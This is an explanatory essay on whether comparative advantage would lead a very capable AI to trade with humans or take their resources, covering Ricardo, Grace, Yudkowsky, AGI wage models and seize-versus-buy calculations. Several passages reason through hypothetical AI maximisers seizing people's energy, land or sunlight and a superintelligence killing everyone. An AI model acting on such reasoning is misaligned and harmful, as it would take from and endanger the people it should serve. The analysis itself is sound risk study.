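A maximiser that could take what others own may still leave it with them if it gains enough by trading. It can gain from trade even when it makes everything more efficiently than they do. Economists have known this for two centuries as the theory of comparative advantage, and some people treat it as a reason to trust very capable AI systems. But the theory compares trading with having no dealings at all, and a very capable agent may have other options, such as taking what it wants.

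### Ricardo's theorem

The English economist David Ricardo explained the idea in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his 1817 book. In his example, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth, and 120 men to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs only 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. If England trades that cloth for Portugal's wine, England gets its wine for the labour of 100 men instead of 120. Portugal gets its cloth for the labour of 80 men instead of 90, so it gains from the trade even though it can make cloth with less labour than England.

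Opportunity cost explains why. The 120 men who make a unit of wine in England could have made 1.2 units of cloth, while the 80 men who make it in Portugal could have made only 0.89. Portugal therefore gives up less cloth for each unit of wine, which gives it a comparative advantage in wine and England one in cloth. Both countries gain if a unit of wine trades for between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth.

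To prove this in general, suppose a strong party needs *s*₁ of its resources to make a unit of good 1 and *s*₂ to make a unit of good 2, while a weak party needs *w*₁ and *w*₂. To make a unit of good 1, the strong party gives up *s*₁/*s*₂ units of good 2, and the weak party gives up *w*₁/*w*₂. If the strong party's ratio is lower, let *p* be an exchange rate between the two ratios, in units of good 2 per unit of good 1.

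- The strong party spends *s*₁ on a unit of good 1 and sells it for *p* units of good 2. Making those itself would have cost *p* × *s*₂, which is more than *s*₁.
- The weak party spends *p* × *w*₂ on the units it hands over. Making the unit of good 1 itself would have cost *w*₁, which is more.

If the strong party becomes a thousand times better at making both goods, *s*₁ and *s*₂ fall by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. So the theorem holds however large the gap in ability is. It fails only if the two ratios are equal, which can happen when a party's ability to make one good changes relative to its ability to make the other. Ricardo pointed out that England might stop importing wine if it found a better way of making it, even if nothing had changed in Portugal.

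Ricardo also saw that the argument depends on capital and labour staying in their own country. Within one country, nobody would keep using 100 men where 80 could produce goods of the same value, because capital would move to the more productive place. If capital and labour could cross borders as easily, he wrote, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would gain if Portugal made both the cloth and the wine. He thought that people's attachment to home and their fear for property they could not directly control prevented this, and he would have been sorry to see those feelings weaken.

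### Hamburgers and cat videos

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies the theorem to a person and an AI. The person can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Making a video means giving up one hamburger for the person and four for the AI, so both gain if the person trades videos for the AI's hamburgers at any rate between one and four hamburgers per video.

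If the person trades the AI one video for two hamburgers, he uses 10,000 joules to make the video and gets hamburgers that would have taken him 20,000 joules to make, so he saves 10,000. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20, so it saves 10. Both benefit, although the AI is 500 times as efficient as the person at making videos and 2,000 times as efficient at making hamburgers.

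The AI saves only 10 joules by trading, so even small transaction costs (the effort of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and checking that the other side delivers) can cancel the gain. If dealing with the person takes more than 10 joules, the AI will do better to make its own video. Better terms would help only slightly. Even if the AI gave just one hamburger for the video, which would leave the person no better off than if he had made the hamburger himself, it would save only 15 joules.

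The person's energy is much more valuable to the AI than his videos, because the AI could make 500 videos with the energy he uses to make one. If taking his 10,000 joules uses *c* joules, the AI gains 10,000 − *c*, which is more than the 10 it gains from the swap whenever *c* is below 9,990. Even if taking them used 9,989 joules, the AI would end up 1 joule better off than if it had traded.

Both limits tighten as the AI improves. In the table below, the AI's costs fall tenfold with each row, while the price stays at two hamburgers.

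| AI's cost per hamburger (joules) | AI's cost per video (joules) | AI's saving from the swap | Cost below which taking 10,000 joules beats the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 9,990 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 9,999 |

The person saves 10,000 joules in every row. The AI saves less in each successive row, because it could make the video itself with less and less energy. The energy it could take from the person stays the same. The theorem guarantees that the AI's saving stays above zero, but not that it stays large enough to matter.

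If dealing with the person always took 15 joules, the AI would trade with him in the first two rows and not in the last two. Part of that energy goes into the AI's own work, such as writing messages, and this part might fall as fast as the energy the AI needs to make a hamburger. The energy used in waiting for a slow partner, or in repairing what an unreliable one breaks, might not fall as fast.

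An attempt to take the energy could also fail. Suppose the world lasts only one day and the person has a million joules, enough for 100 videos. Swapping all the videos would save the AI 1,000 joules. If the AI would lose only this trade by failing, it should try whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* puts the threshold at one in fifty thousand, but by the example's own figures, an attempt at those odds would yield only 20 joules on average, less than the AI would save by trading. The threshold is much higher if the AI can lose something of its own. If it would also lose a million joules by failing, it would need a slightly better than even chance of success.

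The essay concludes that comparative advantage makes the AI trade with people who already have some protection from seizure, but adds no security for people without it. This is nearly right, except that the prospect of losing the trade does deter the AI slightly, since it would lose 10 joules for each video.

However, the AI could also buy the energy. On his own, the person can turn 10,000 joules into one hamburger, so he would gain by selling them for two. The AI would use 10 joules to make the two hamburgers and end up 9,990 joules ahead. Stealing the energy would then be better for the AI only if it took less than 10 joules. As with English capital in Ricardo's chapter, the energy would move to where it produces most, and its owner would benefit. But he would be living off his property, as a landlord does, instead of his work. If several AIs bid against each other, the price could rise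 towards 2,000 hamburgers, the most that anyone could make with the energy. He would be far richer, but each AI would also save far more by stealing the energy instead of buying it.

Strong countries usually trade with weaker ones, but *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives several reasons why countries are a poor guide to the danger. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone by such margins. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which a conqueror can't easily put to use. War damages the attacker too, governments seldom plan for the very long term, and leaders have to win over their elites and the public. Most of these reasons concern the drawbacks of conquest, so peace between unequal countries is weak evidence that gains from trade alone would restrain a stronger party.

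### The option of being left alone

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) points out that the theorem excludes conquest by assuming that each party owns itself and that the other will leave it alone if it refuses to trade. In Ricardo's example, either country can refuse and live on what it makes, so neither accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than it would be without trade.

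The essay then supposes that a dictator of England conquers Portugal and decides what everyone there produces. He would still divide the work efficiently, according to opportunity costs, but whether the Portuguese gained or lost would depend on what he wanted for them. Similarly, an AI that could command the person's labour but couldn't use his energy directly would still have him make videos, but it would give him no hamburgers in return, saving 20 joules per video.

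The theorem therefore uses the no-interaction baseline, not the disagreement point. Specialisation can be efficient under an agreement like the one the farmer signed under threat, and even under slavery.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that people could gain from trading with ants. She is responding to a common argument that AI won't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. The comparison suggests that the strong have no use for the weak, or can simply take whatever they want from them. Grace thinks this gets the reason wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, keep other insects off crops, carry glue into small cracks and look for leaks inside walls. They could also help just by staying out of people's kitchens. People can kill ants and take their soil and crumbs, but they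 can get almost none of these services by force.

Grace estimates what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she guesses that $5 would be enough to draw a colony away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If they need three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram animal, they move about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor. So a colony could keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour.

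Grace thinks the trade doesn't happen because people can't communicate with ants. Nobody can tell them what to do or promise them payment. Ants may also lack the concepts to understand an offer, or the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. These transaction costs rule out a trade that would otherwise benefit both sides. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so she thinks this obstacle won't apply to them.

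Critics replied that communication isn't enough for trade. People communicate fairly well with dogs and horses, but they own these animals instead of bargaining with them, and they breed the obedient ones and get rid of the difficult ones. Beekeepers subdue their bees with smoke, take the honey and leave cheap syrup in its place. Even a dog that could negotiate would have little to bargain with, since its owner could breed a more willing dog.

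Communication also makes threats possible. Suppose poisoning an ant colony costs a householder $20, and the ants would leave for $1. If they could talk, both sides would gain from the payment. But the householder could instead tell the ants he will poison them, and if they believed him they would leave for nothing. Grace counts "go over there and we won't kill you" as a gain from communication, and the ants would prefer it to being poisoned without warning. Whether it is an offer, a threat or a fair warning to trespassers depends on who has a right to the kitchen.

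Grace's defenders use mosquitoes to argue that failed coordination, not unequal power, usually prevents trade. People would supply mosquitoes with stored cattle blood if they promised never to bite anyone, because that would cost less than exterminating them. But mosquitoes could get this deal only because they do people so much harm. Creatures that could communicate just as well but couldn't hurt anyone, and had nothing else to offer, wouldn't get it.

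The most serious reply to Grace is that the weaker side could be replaced. One critic argued that trade with ants would require easy communication, ants that keep bargains and some job they do reliably. The critic added that there must also be no way to get the job done with fewer resources, such as by using ants engineered to accept less. The critic expected people to fail this last condition, because a machine could use fewer resources to do anything a human does.

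An AI's greater efficiency doesn't by itself rule out trade with people. The AI in the hamburger example can make a video with a tiny fraction of the energy the person uses, and it still gains by buying his. Its efficiency becomes a decisive reason to replace him if it can also get hold of the resources that support him, because it then has to compare his work with what it could do with his energy and land. What human work would earn also depends on whether companies can make as many copies of the machine as they like.

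Grace partly concedes the point. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually be better than people at everything. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. She adds that this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while. That is a reason to expect some trade during a transition, but it doesn't settle what happens afterwards.

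### Sunlight, horses and land

Others expect AI to leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system is so much larger. "Effective accelerationists", who want faster AI development, often make this argument, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky answered them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines superintelligences that surround the Sun with a shell of energy collectors. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so leaving a gap for its sunlight would mean giving up that fraction of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods magnate, is $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger that much, but this doesn't mean he will.

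Yudkowsky argues that an agent gives up even a trivial amount only if it gets something it values in return. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that cared about people could therefore spare that much even in a far smaller solar system, but one that didn't care would gain nothing by doing so, whatever the solar system's size.

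The argument also assumes that at least some superintelligences want all the sunlight they can get. Yudkowsky thinks commercial pressure will produce such systems. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, about $100 million by one reader's estimate. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault does some good, but Arnault spends money on aims he has chosen. His whole fortune would pay for only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77.18, and he could spend it on far more things than that. His generosity is therefore little comfort unless AI happens to care about the right things. Some readers thought AI might care about people a little, which would be a reason for hope that doesn't depend on trade or the size of the solar system.

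Another objection was that people would be asking to keep what they already have, not asking for a gift. Most humans see a big moral difference between refusing to give someone $77 and taking $77 from him. A maximiser that values only its own holdings doesn't, because forgoing sunlight and giving it away reduce its income by the same amount. The two cases do differ in practice, because a stranger can't retaliate if Arnault ignores his letter, while people about to lose their sunlight may fight back.

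One reader developed this into a broader criticism, that the essay shows only that the theorem doesn't guarantee a deal, not that trade would fail. The critic argued that a system that attacked people would have to overcome their resistance and any laws that protected them, and that other AI systems might stop trusting it. The materials it could get from human bodies are worth little, so even minor difficulties might outweigh the gain. Defenders answered that the essay was only meant to refute one bad argument. They also expected a superintelligence to develop tiny machines or a virus that could kill everyone before anyone could respond. The critic thought that earlier advances would have improved people's defences by then.

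The Earth's small share of the Sun's output also helps the critic's case. An agent that won't give away $77 for nothing won't spend $78 to gain $77, so if superintelligences would lose more in a fight over the Earth's sunlight than the sunlight was worth to them, they would leave the gap. But even that small share is about 200,000 times the power that everyone's bodies use. Superintelligences would also need to win only once to keep receiving the sunlight, so to deter them, people would have to be able to inflict a loss worth many years of it. And the share is tiny only for a system that already collects energy across the solar system. A system still confined to the Earth would find most of the resources within its reach here, though it might also depend more on people.

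People could also try to pay for their sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault would buy it only if he valued the cookie at more than $77 and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Likewise, people would have to use their sunlight to make something a superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. The theorem gives no reason to expect that they could.

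Yudkowsky accepts the theorem of comparative advantage and gives an example with hotdogs and buns, where trade lets two countries meet their needs with 25 and 45 hours of work instead of 26 and 50. He objects that such calculations assume the workers will continue to exist. Horses, for example, lost their work to motor vehicles, and it isn't always profitable to feed a horse.

Suppose a horse eats hay worth 4 a day and does haulage worth 10, until a lorry can do the same haulage for 3. Haulage may still be the horse's comparative advantage, but nobody will now pay more than 3 for it, so the owner loses at least 1 a day by keeping the horse. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives a different explanation, that horses never chose to work for their owners and could not leave. Both explanations are needed. A free horse with its own pasture could have ignored the lorry and gone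 on grazing, but without pasture it would have had to earn its hay, and haulage no longer paid enough to cover the cost.

How people fare also depends heavily on whether they keep their land and sunlight. Yudkowsky's example is the European colonisation of the Americas. He writes that the theorem doesn't imply that Europeans could get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because Native Americans' labour "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on". *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* corrects the wording by noting that the theorem does imply that peaceful trade could make Europeans richer than having no dealings at all, but that they might get richer still by taking the land.

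Some writers even claim that Europeans hardly traded with Native Americans. Critics point to the large fur and deerskin trades, the use of wampum (shell beads) as legal currency in Massachusetts at times, and the large areas of land that colonists bought from tribes. Others reply that the trade was small compared with the theft, and that colonists often imposed the deals or obtained them by deception. Counting signed treaties would therefore overstate how much exchange took place.

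Much stronger parties have sometimes traded with weaker ones, but there is less historical evidence that trade protects the weaker party's property. Colonists needed Native American hunters to supply furs, but they could farm the land without its former owners.

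## What the weaker side's work is worth when labour can be copied

Suppose the law protects everyone's land, savings and labour, so the owners of a very capable AI get only what other people agree to sell them. Many people would still have little to sell except their work. Comparative advantage determines which jobs it makes sense for them to do, but not whether those jobs pay enough to live on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the theory would still hold if people were left with only a few tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

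Ricardo gave each country a fixed number of workers, so England could make more cloth only by making less wine. The owner of an AI can add workers by buying more computing power and running more copies. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, notes that when one country is large enough, it makes both goods itself, and its costs set the price at which the small country trades. If the AI is the large country in the hamburger example, a video trades for four hamburgers, the best terms the person could hope for. He gains from this trade if he already has the 10,000 joules he needs to make a video. If he has to buy that energy, he loses heavily, because he pays for 10,000 joules and sells something the AI could make with 20.

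### The ceiling on pay

Suppose a firm needs an hour of bookkeeping, and $2 of computing does it as well as a person would. The firm won't pay a bookkeeper more than $2 for that hour, so he earns at most $20 in a ten-hour day, even if he needs $60 a day for food and rent.

Customers may prefer a person, or find a person more trouble. Let *c* be the cost of the computing that would do an hour's work, *p* the extra that a customer will pay to have a person do it, and *h* the extra cost of dealing with a person. The most a worker can charge for an hour is then

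*w* = *c* + *p* − *h*.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* gives reasons to expect *h* to be large. An AI may finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. Most jobs also use something valuable, such as a delivery van, and its owner won't hand it to a human driver if an AI crashes less often. If *h* is more than *c* and *p* together, nobody will hire the person, even if they work for free.

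### Scarce computing

The ceiling on what human work is worth is low only if computing is cheap, and computing might be expensive if AI has more valuable things to do with it. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day do every job better than people, but thinks most people could still have well-paid work. He compares AI to an investor who types faster than his secretary but still employs him, because typing would take time away from deals. The world's computing power is limited, as the investor's time is. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* likewise argues that people are limited by time and AI by computing power, and that this difference is enough to keep people in work.

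In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor provides an appointment worth $200. Using the computing for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human sees the patient even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

This works as long as the computing sells for more than $1,000. If supplying it costs much less than that, companies will build more data centres. Once they have filled the engineering jobs worth $2,000, they will move on to jobs worth less, and the price of computing will fall. If patients value a human appointment at one-fifth of an AI's, the doctor's pay will then fall too.

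| Price of the computing for one appointment | Most the human doctor can charge |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 |

Smith anticipates the objection that computing will become cheap. He replies that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using it for minor jobs keeps rising "without limit". Restrepo's model supports part of this. In his basic version, the value of a unit of computing falls as computing accumulates, then settles above zero. In another version, AI also does scientific research, and each discovery makes all computing more productive. The value of a unit then keeps rising, and his equations imply that the wage ceiling rises too. So Smith's prediction depends on continued technical progress, not only on more computing power.

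Computing may stay scarce for a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, the world has the computing power of between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. That power would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion brains. The comparison is rough, because an AI may need far less computing than a brain to do a particular job.

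Smith makes an exception for energy. Human bodies don't use computing power directly, but people and data centres both need energy. If companies could turn energy into computing without hitting some other limit, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. He compares this to cash crops in India in the late 1800s. Historians think these crops worsened a famine that killed millions, as markets sent local resources to rich buyers far away.

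Smith doubts that energy will be the main limit. Under Rock's Law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so he infers that something other than energy makes chips expensive. But a factory that costs twice as much may produce chips with far more than twice the computing power, so the rule doesn't show that computing is getting more expensive. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* about two years later, he gave the exception more prominence. He wrote that the economic danger was data centres taking too much land and energy, and he favoured laws to limit this.

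### What happens to wages when machines can do everything

Economists have modelled economies with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, assumes that a finite amount of computing can eventually replace any kind of human work. He also assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit and that markets are competitive.

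He calls work a bottleneck if it must expand for the economy to keep growing, as energy production must, and supplementary if the economy can grow without more of it, which might include crafts and hospitality. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, because the number of people is fixed and relying on them would hold back the rest of the economy. People can still work alongside AI, and they may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

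From then on, a worker adds as much to output as the computing that would replace him. If *A* is the value of a unit of computing and *CEU* is the number of units needed to reproduce his hardest task, his wage is

*W* = *A* × *CEU*.

People in supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, since otherwise it would be profitable to replace them. So a job may remain unautomated because it already pays too little to justify the computing. As computing grows and the number of workers doesn't, labour's share of income approaches zero, although wages don't.

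In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) derive a similar wage in a different way and show how suddenly wages might reach that level. They break work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one can't fully make up for too little of another.

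At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the others, and their work becomes more valuable because the rest of production depends on it. Eventually too few tasks remain to occupy everyone. Some people return to tasks that machines also do, where they can earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead, and competition brings everyone else's pay down to the same level. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to an economy with ten units of capital for each unit of labour and tasks that complement each other strongly. Output and wages both start at 1.

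| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

After the fourth row, the worker's wage falls by 85 percent, while output keeps rising and machines still can't do 9 percent of the tasks. A worker who looked only at the first four rows would conclude that automation was good for him.

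*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the mechanism as a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and capital accumulation, which makes the remaining human work more productive. Korinek and Suh simulate several versions of this race. If machines take twenty years to learn to do everything, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the twenty years are up. If machines take five years, wages collapse after about three. If automation comes in a burst but machines still can't do some tasks, wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

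Restrepo's claim that total wages will be higher after AGI than before it seems to contradict these results, mostly because he uses a different baseline. He starts from an economy with no computing at all, which resembles the first row of the table, while the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model starts from the peak. Workers could lose 85 percent of their peak pay, a serious loss, and still earn as much as people did before computing.

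Restrepo reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so if AGI lowered their total wages, they would do better in the zone. The market therefore can't push them below their no-interaction baseline as long as they can go back to it. This guarantee covers workers as a group, so people with a particular skill can still lose. Restrepo also acknowledges that the guarantee fails if production needs another scarce resource, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it.

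### When land is scarce

Suppose 100 people farm 100 plots of land. Their daily output in sacks of grain is the square root of the product of the number of workers and the number of plots, which is 100 sacks. In a competitive market, half goes to the workers and half to the landowners, so each worker earns half a sack a day and each plot earns half a sack in rent. Then the owners of an AI add 9,900 robots that work exactly as well as people.

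| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output (sacks a day) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wage per worker | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Rent per plot | 0.5 | 5 |
| Income of a person who owns one plot and works | 1 | 5.05 |
| Income of a person who owns no land | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Output is ten times as high, but a landless worker earns a tenth of what he did. He can't do better by farming on his own, because a plot now rents for 5 sacks and one person working it grows only 1. Nobody has robbed or threatened him. Like the baker who lost customers to a newcomer, he had no right to his employer's future business. A person who owns a plot is five times as rich as before. Restrepo likewise argues that total human income, wages and rents together, still rises even if wages fall.

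Barnett (2025) bases his argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* on this kind of scarcity. In an economy of people, he notes, wages can't stay below what a worker needs to survive, because workers would die and labour would become scarce again. AI removes that floor because the supply of labour would shrink only when wages no longer covered the cost of running the machines, which may be well below the cost of feeding a person. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within twenty years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a hundred.

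These are guesses, and Barnett expects innovation to support wages for some time. In the farming example, technology would have to become ten times as productive to restore the old wage. He thinks that might happen, but that productivity can't keep growing for ever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

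Korinek and Suh find that even a modest role for scarce resources can reverse wage growth. In one simulation, automation is slow and some tasks always remain for people, so wages would otherwise rise indefinitely. If a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital by year 25. In a separate simulation, where AI speeds up research, wages grow faster and faster. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but don't model them together, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

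### What else could support people

The bookkeeper needs $6 an hour and can charge $2. There are several ways he might make up the difference.

**Customers might pay extra for a person.** Mohseni reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, believes people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage over AI. In the formula, this is a high *p*, and the bookkeeper would need at least $4. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for those that society might reserve for people after machines can do them, such as priest and judge. They find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing. But the preference for people might not survive if machines became much fairer judges, or if people could no longer tell robot priests from human ones. Restrepo doubts that parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. Customers would also need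 money to pay for human work, and people who own nothing could sell each other haircuts but would still have to buy food from someone who owns land.

**There might always be new work.** Smith points out that nobody was a dance therapist in 1950. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Writing instructions for an AI, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the result. A machine that can do all of these tasks can do the new job. New work would protect wages permanently only if there were an endless supply of tasks too hard for current machines, and automation used it up slowly enough. With the parameter values Korinek and Suh choose, wages keep growing if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 18 percent a year, and grow fastest when it shrinks by 9 percent. A government could slow automation to stay within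 those limits, but if machines could otherwise do everything, the country would eventually give up almost all of its potential output.

**People might live on income from capital.** The bookkeeper could manage with $40 a day in dividends, rent or public payments. Restrepo suggests taxing the income from computing to fund a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns. With enough to share, people could be much richer than they are now without earning anything. Barnett stresses that his forecast is about wages and that people could still live well on other income. But someone with no capital can't buy much of it on $20 a day, so he would depend on others for a share. Smith expects governments to step in before people starve. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that this may be true, but it is a prediction about politics and no longer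 an argument from comparative advantage.

**Goods might become cheaper.** If AI does most of the work of producing food and housing, the bookkeeper's $60 of expenses might fall to $20. This would help him only if the prices of the things he needs fell at least as fast as his pay. That is plausible for legal advice or entertainment, which take mostly labour to produce, but less plausible for food and housing if AI companies want the same land and energy. In the farming example, the robots raised the total harvest tenfold, but a person's daily wage bought a tenth as much grain.

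### Horses and tractors

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960 as tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Earlier machines had increased demand for horses, because railways brought more goods to stations and horses hauled them the rest of the way. As in Korinek and Suh's model, machines that did part of the job made the remaining work more valuable until other machines could do that work too.

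The history of horses also tests some of the replies. Smith notes that calories became cheaper over the period, but this didn't save the horses. Urban land for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals became too expensive. Some people still paid for horses to ride and race because they liked them, but that kept only a small part of the old population in work.

The comparison with horses is weakest on property. Horses owned no land or shares, so all the gains from the new machines went to people. They also couldn't vote for public support, and their owners decided how many would be born. The fall in their numbers therefore doesn't show what happens to workers who can draw on land, savings or public support, and most people in rich countries have some claim on at least one of these. The comparison fits best where people have only their labour and nobody is obliged to support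 them.

Suppose the bookkeeper is in that position and agrees to work for $1.90 an hour. The firm saves 10 cents an hour, and he earns $1.90 an hour that he wouldn't otherwise have. After ten hours they are $20 better off in total, so the exchange is positive-sum, but he is still $41 short of what he needs to live. A maximiser that fully respected his property but cared only about its own profit would have no reason to pay him the rest.

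## When seizing is cheaper than buying

The bookkeeper may lose his living, but the law still protects his house and savings. Without that protection, an agent that wanted something he owned could take it if that cost less than buying it.

Write *V* for what an asset is worth to the agent, *P* for its price and *D* for the cost of dealing with the owner. Buying the asset yields

*V* − *P* − *D*.

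An attempt to seize it may fail, and may damage it. Let *q* be the chance of success, *s* the fraction of the value that survives, *F* the cost of the force and *R* the expected cost of retaliation. Seizing then yields

*q* × *s* × *V* − *F* − *R*.

The table compares the two for an asset worth 100 with a price of 60 and a dealing cost of 1, when nobody retaliates.

| | Costly force | Cheap force |
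|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 99% |
| Share of the value destroyed | 30% | 5% |
| Cost of force | 30 | 5 |
| Gain from seizing | 33 | 89 |
| Gain from buying | 39 | 39 |

The agent buys in the first case and seizes in the second. Any one of the three improvements would be enough to make it switch. Starting from the first column, cheaper force alone would raise the gain from seizing to 58, less destruction alone would raise it to 55.5, and the better chance of success alone would raise it to 39.3, which is just enough.

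Some assets keep more of their value than others when seized. Ore loses almost none in a raid, while a workshop may be worth little once its craftsmen have fled.

In the second column, buying would be the better choice only if the expected cost of retaliation exceeded 50. But retaliation is also costly for the victims, and in Thompson's model people punish a theft only if recovering the goods and imposing the penalty costs them less than the theft did. An owner who lost something worth 21 to him would not spend 30 on punishing the thief unless he had committed himself to doing so or someone else was paying.

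The comparison covers a single encounter, so it leaves out the possibility that victims might produce less if the agent kept robbing them. It also treats a 90 percent chance of getting 70 as equal to a certain 63, but a risk-averse agent would prefer the certain 63.

### How a threat lowers the price

The price of 60 comes from a bargain. If the owner values keeping the asset at 21, a price of 60 splits the gain equally, with 39 each for him and the agent. But this assumes that the agent will leave without the asset if they can't agree. If it might seize the asset instead, it has no reason to pay more than 66 when force is costly, or about 10 when force is cheap.

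How far the price falls depends on what happens when talks fail. If the agent always raids, the raid is the disagreement point, and Nash's rule splits the gains from avoiding it. If the agent can keep bargaining instead, the owner may refuse a low offer because he doubts the threat to raid. When force is costly, he can hold out for 60, because the agent would rather pay that than raid. He can't do so when force is cheap, because the agent would then rather raid.

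| | Costly force | Cheap force |
|---|---|---|
| Price if the agent raids whenever talks fail | 34 | 5 |
| Price if the agent raids only when that beats paying | 60 | 10 |

When force takes little effort, the owner gives up something he values at 21 for 10 at most. As in the farmer's agreement, the stronger party extracts value without a raid, so the number of robberies may be a poor measure of how much it takes.

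A stronger party may also choose what to seize with the later bargain in mind. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) gives an example in which the weaker party starts with all the goods, four units of each of two kinds. Both parties prefer a balance of the two. The stronger party can seize only a limited amount, and each unit of the first good uses up more of that limit than a unit of the second.

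If the stronger party could only consume what it seized, it would take 2 units of the first good and 2⅔ of the second. If it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer afterwards, it does better to seize 1 unit of the first and all 4 of the second, although it likes that combination less. The weaker party then has 3 units of the first good and none of the second, and will give up a lot for a better balance. It accepts ¾ of a unit of each, which leaves the stronger party with 3¼ of each. If the stronger party had seized the combination it preferred, a similar offer would have left it with only about 2.35 of each. So an agent may seize a good it has little use for because the owner needs that good and will trade a lot to get some of it back.

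### Arms, guards and the chance of winning

The chance of a successful seizure depends on what both sides spend. Economists describe this with a contest success function, which turns each side's arms into a probability of winning, as the lobbying formula did with spending. The version that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe as the most common gives the first side a probability of

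*p* = *G*₁ᵐ / (*G*₁ᵐ + *G*₂ᵐ),

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the two sides' arms. The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. A side with twice as many arms as its opponent wins 67 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 80 percent if *m* is 2 and 94 percent if *m* is 4. One way to derive the formula is to multiply each side's arms by a random amount of luck and let the larger result win. A high *m* then means that luck varies little.

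In this version, only the ratio of arms matters, so 2 guns against 1 gives the same odds as 200 against 100. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared it with a version in which the difference matters:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*G*₂ − *G*₁))).

Under the difference formula with *k* at 0.1, a side with 2 guns against 1 wins 52 percent of the time, and a side with 200 against 100 almost always wins. An unarmed side has a 27 percent chance against 10 guns under this formula, whereas under the ratio formula it always loses to an armed one.

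Defenders often have an advantage that neither formula includes. If a defender wins 80 percent of the time against an equally armed attacker and *m* is 1, the attacker needs four times the defender's arms for an even chance. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate these functions from real conflicts, so any particular value of *m* is an assumption.

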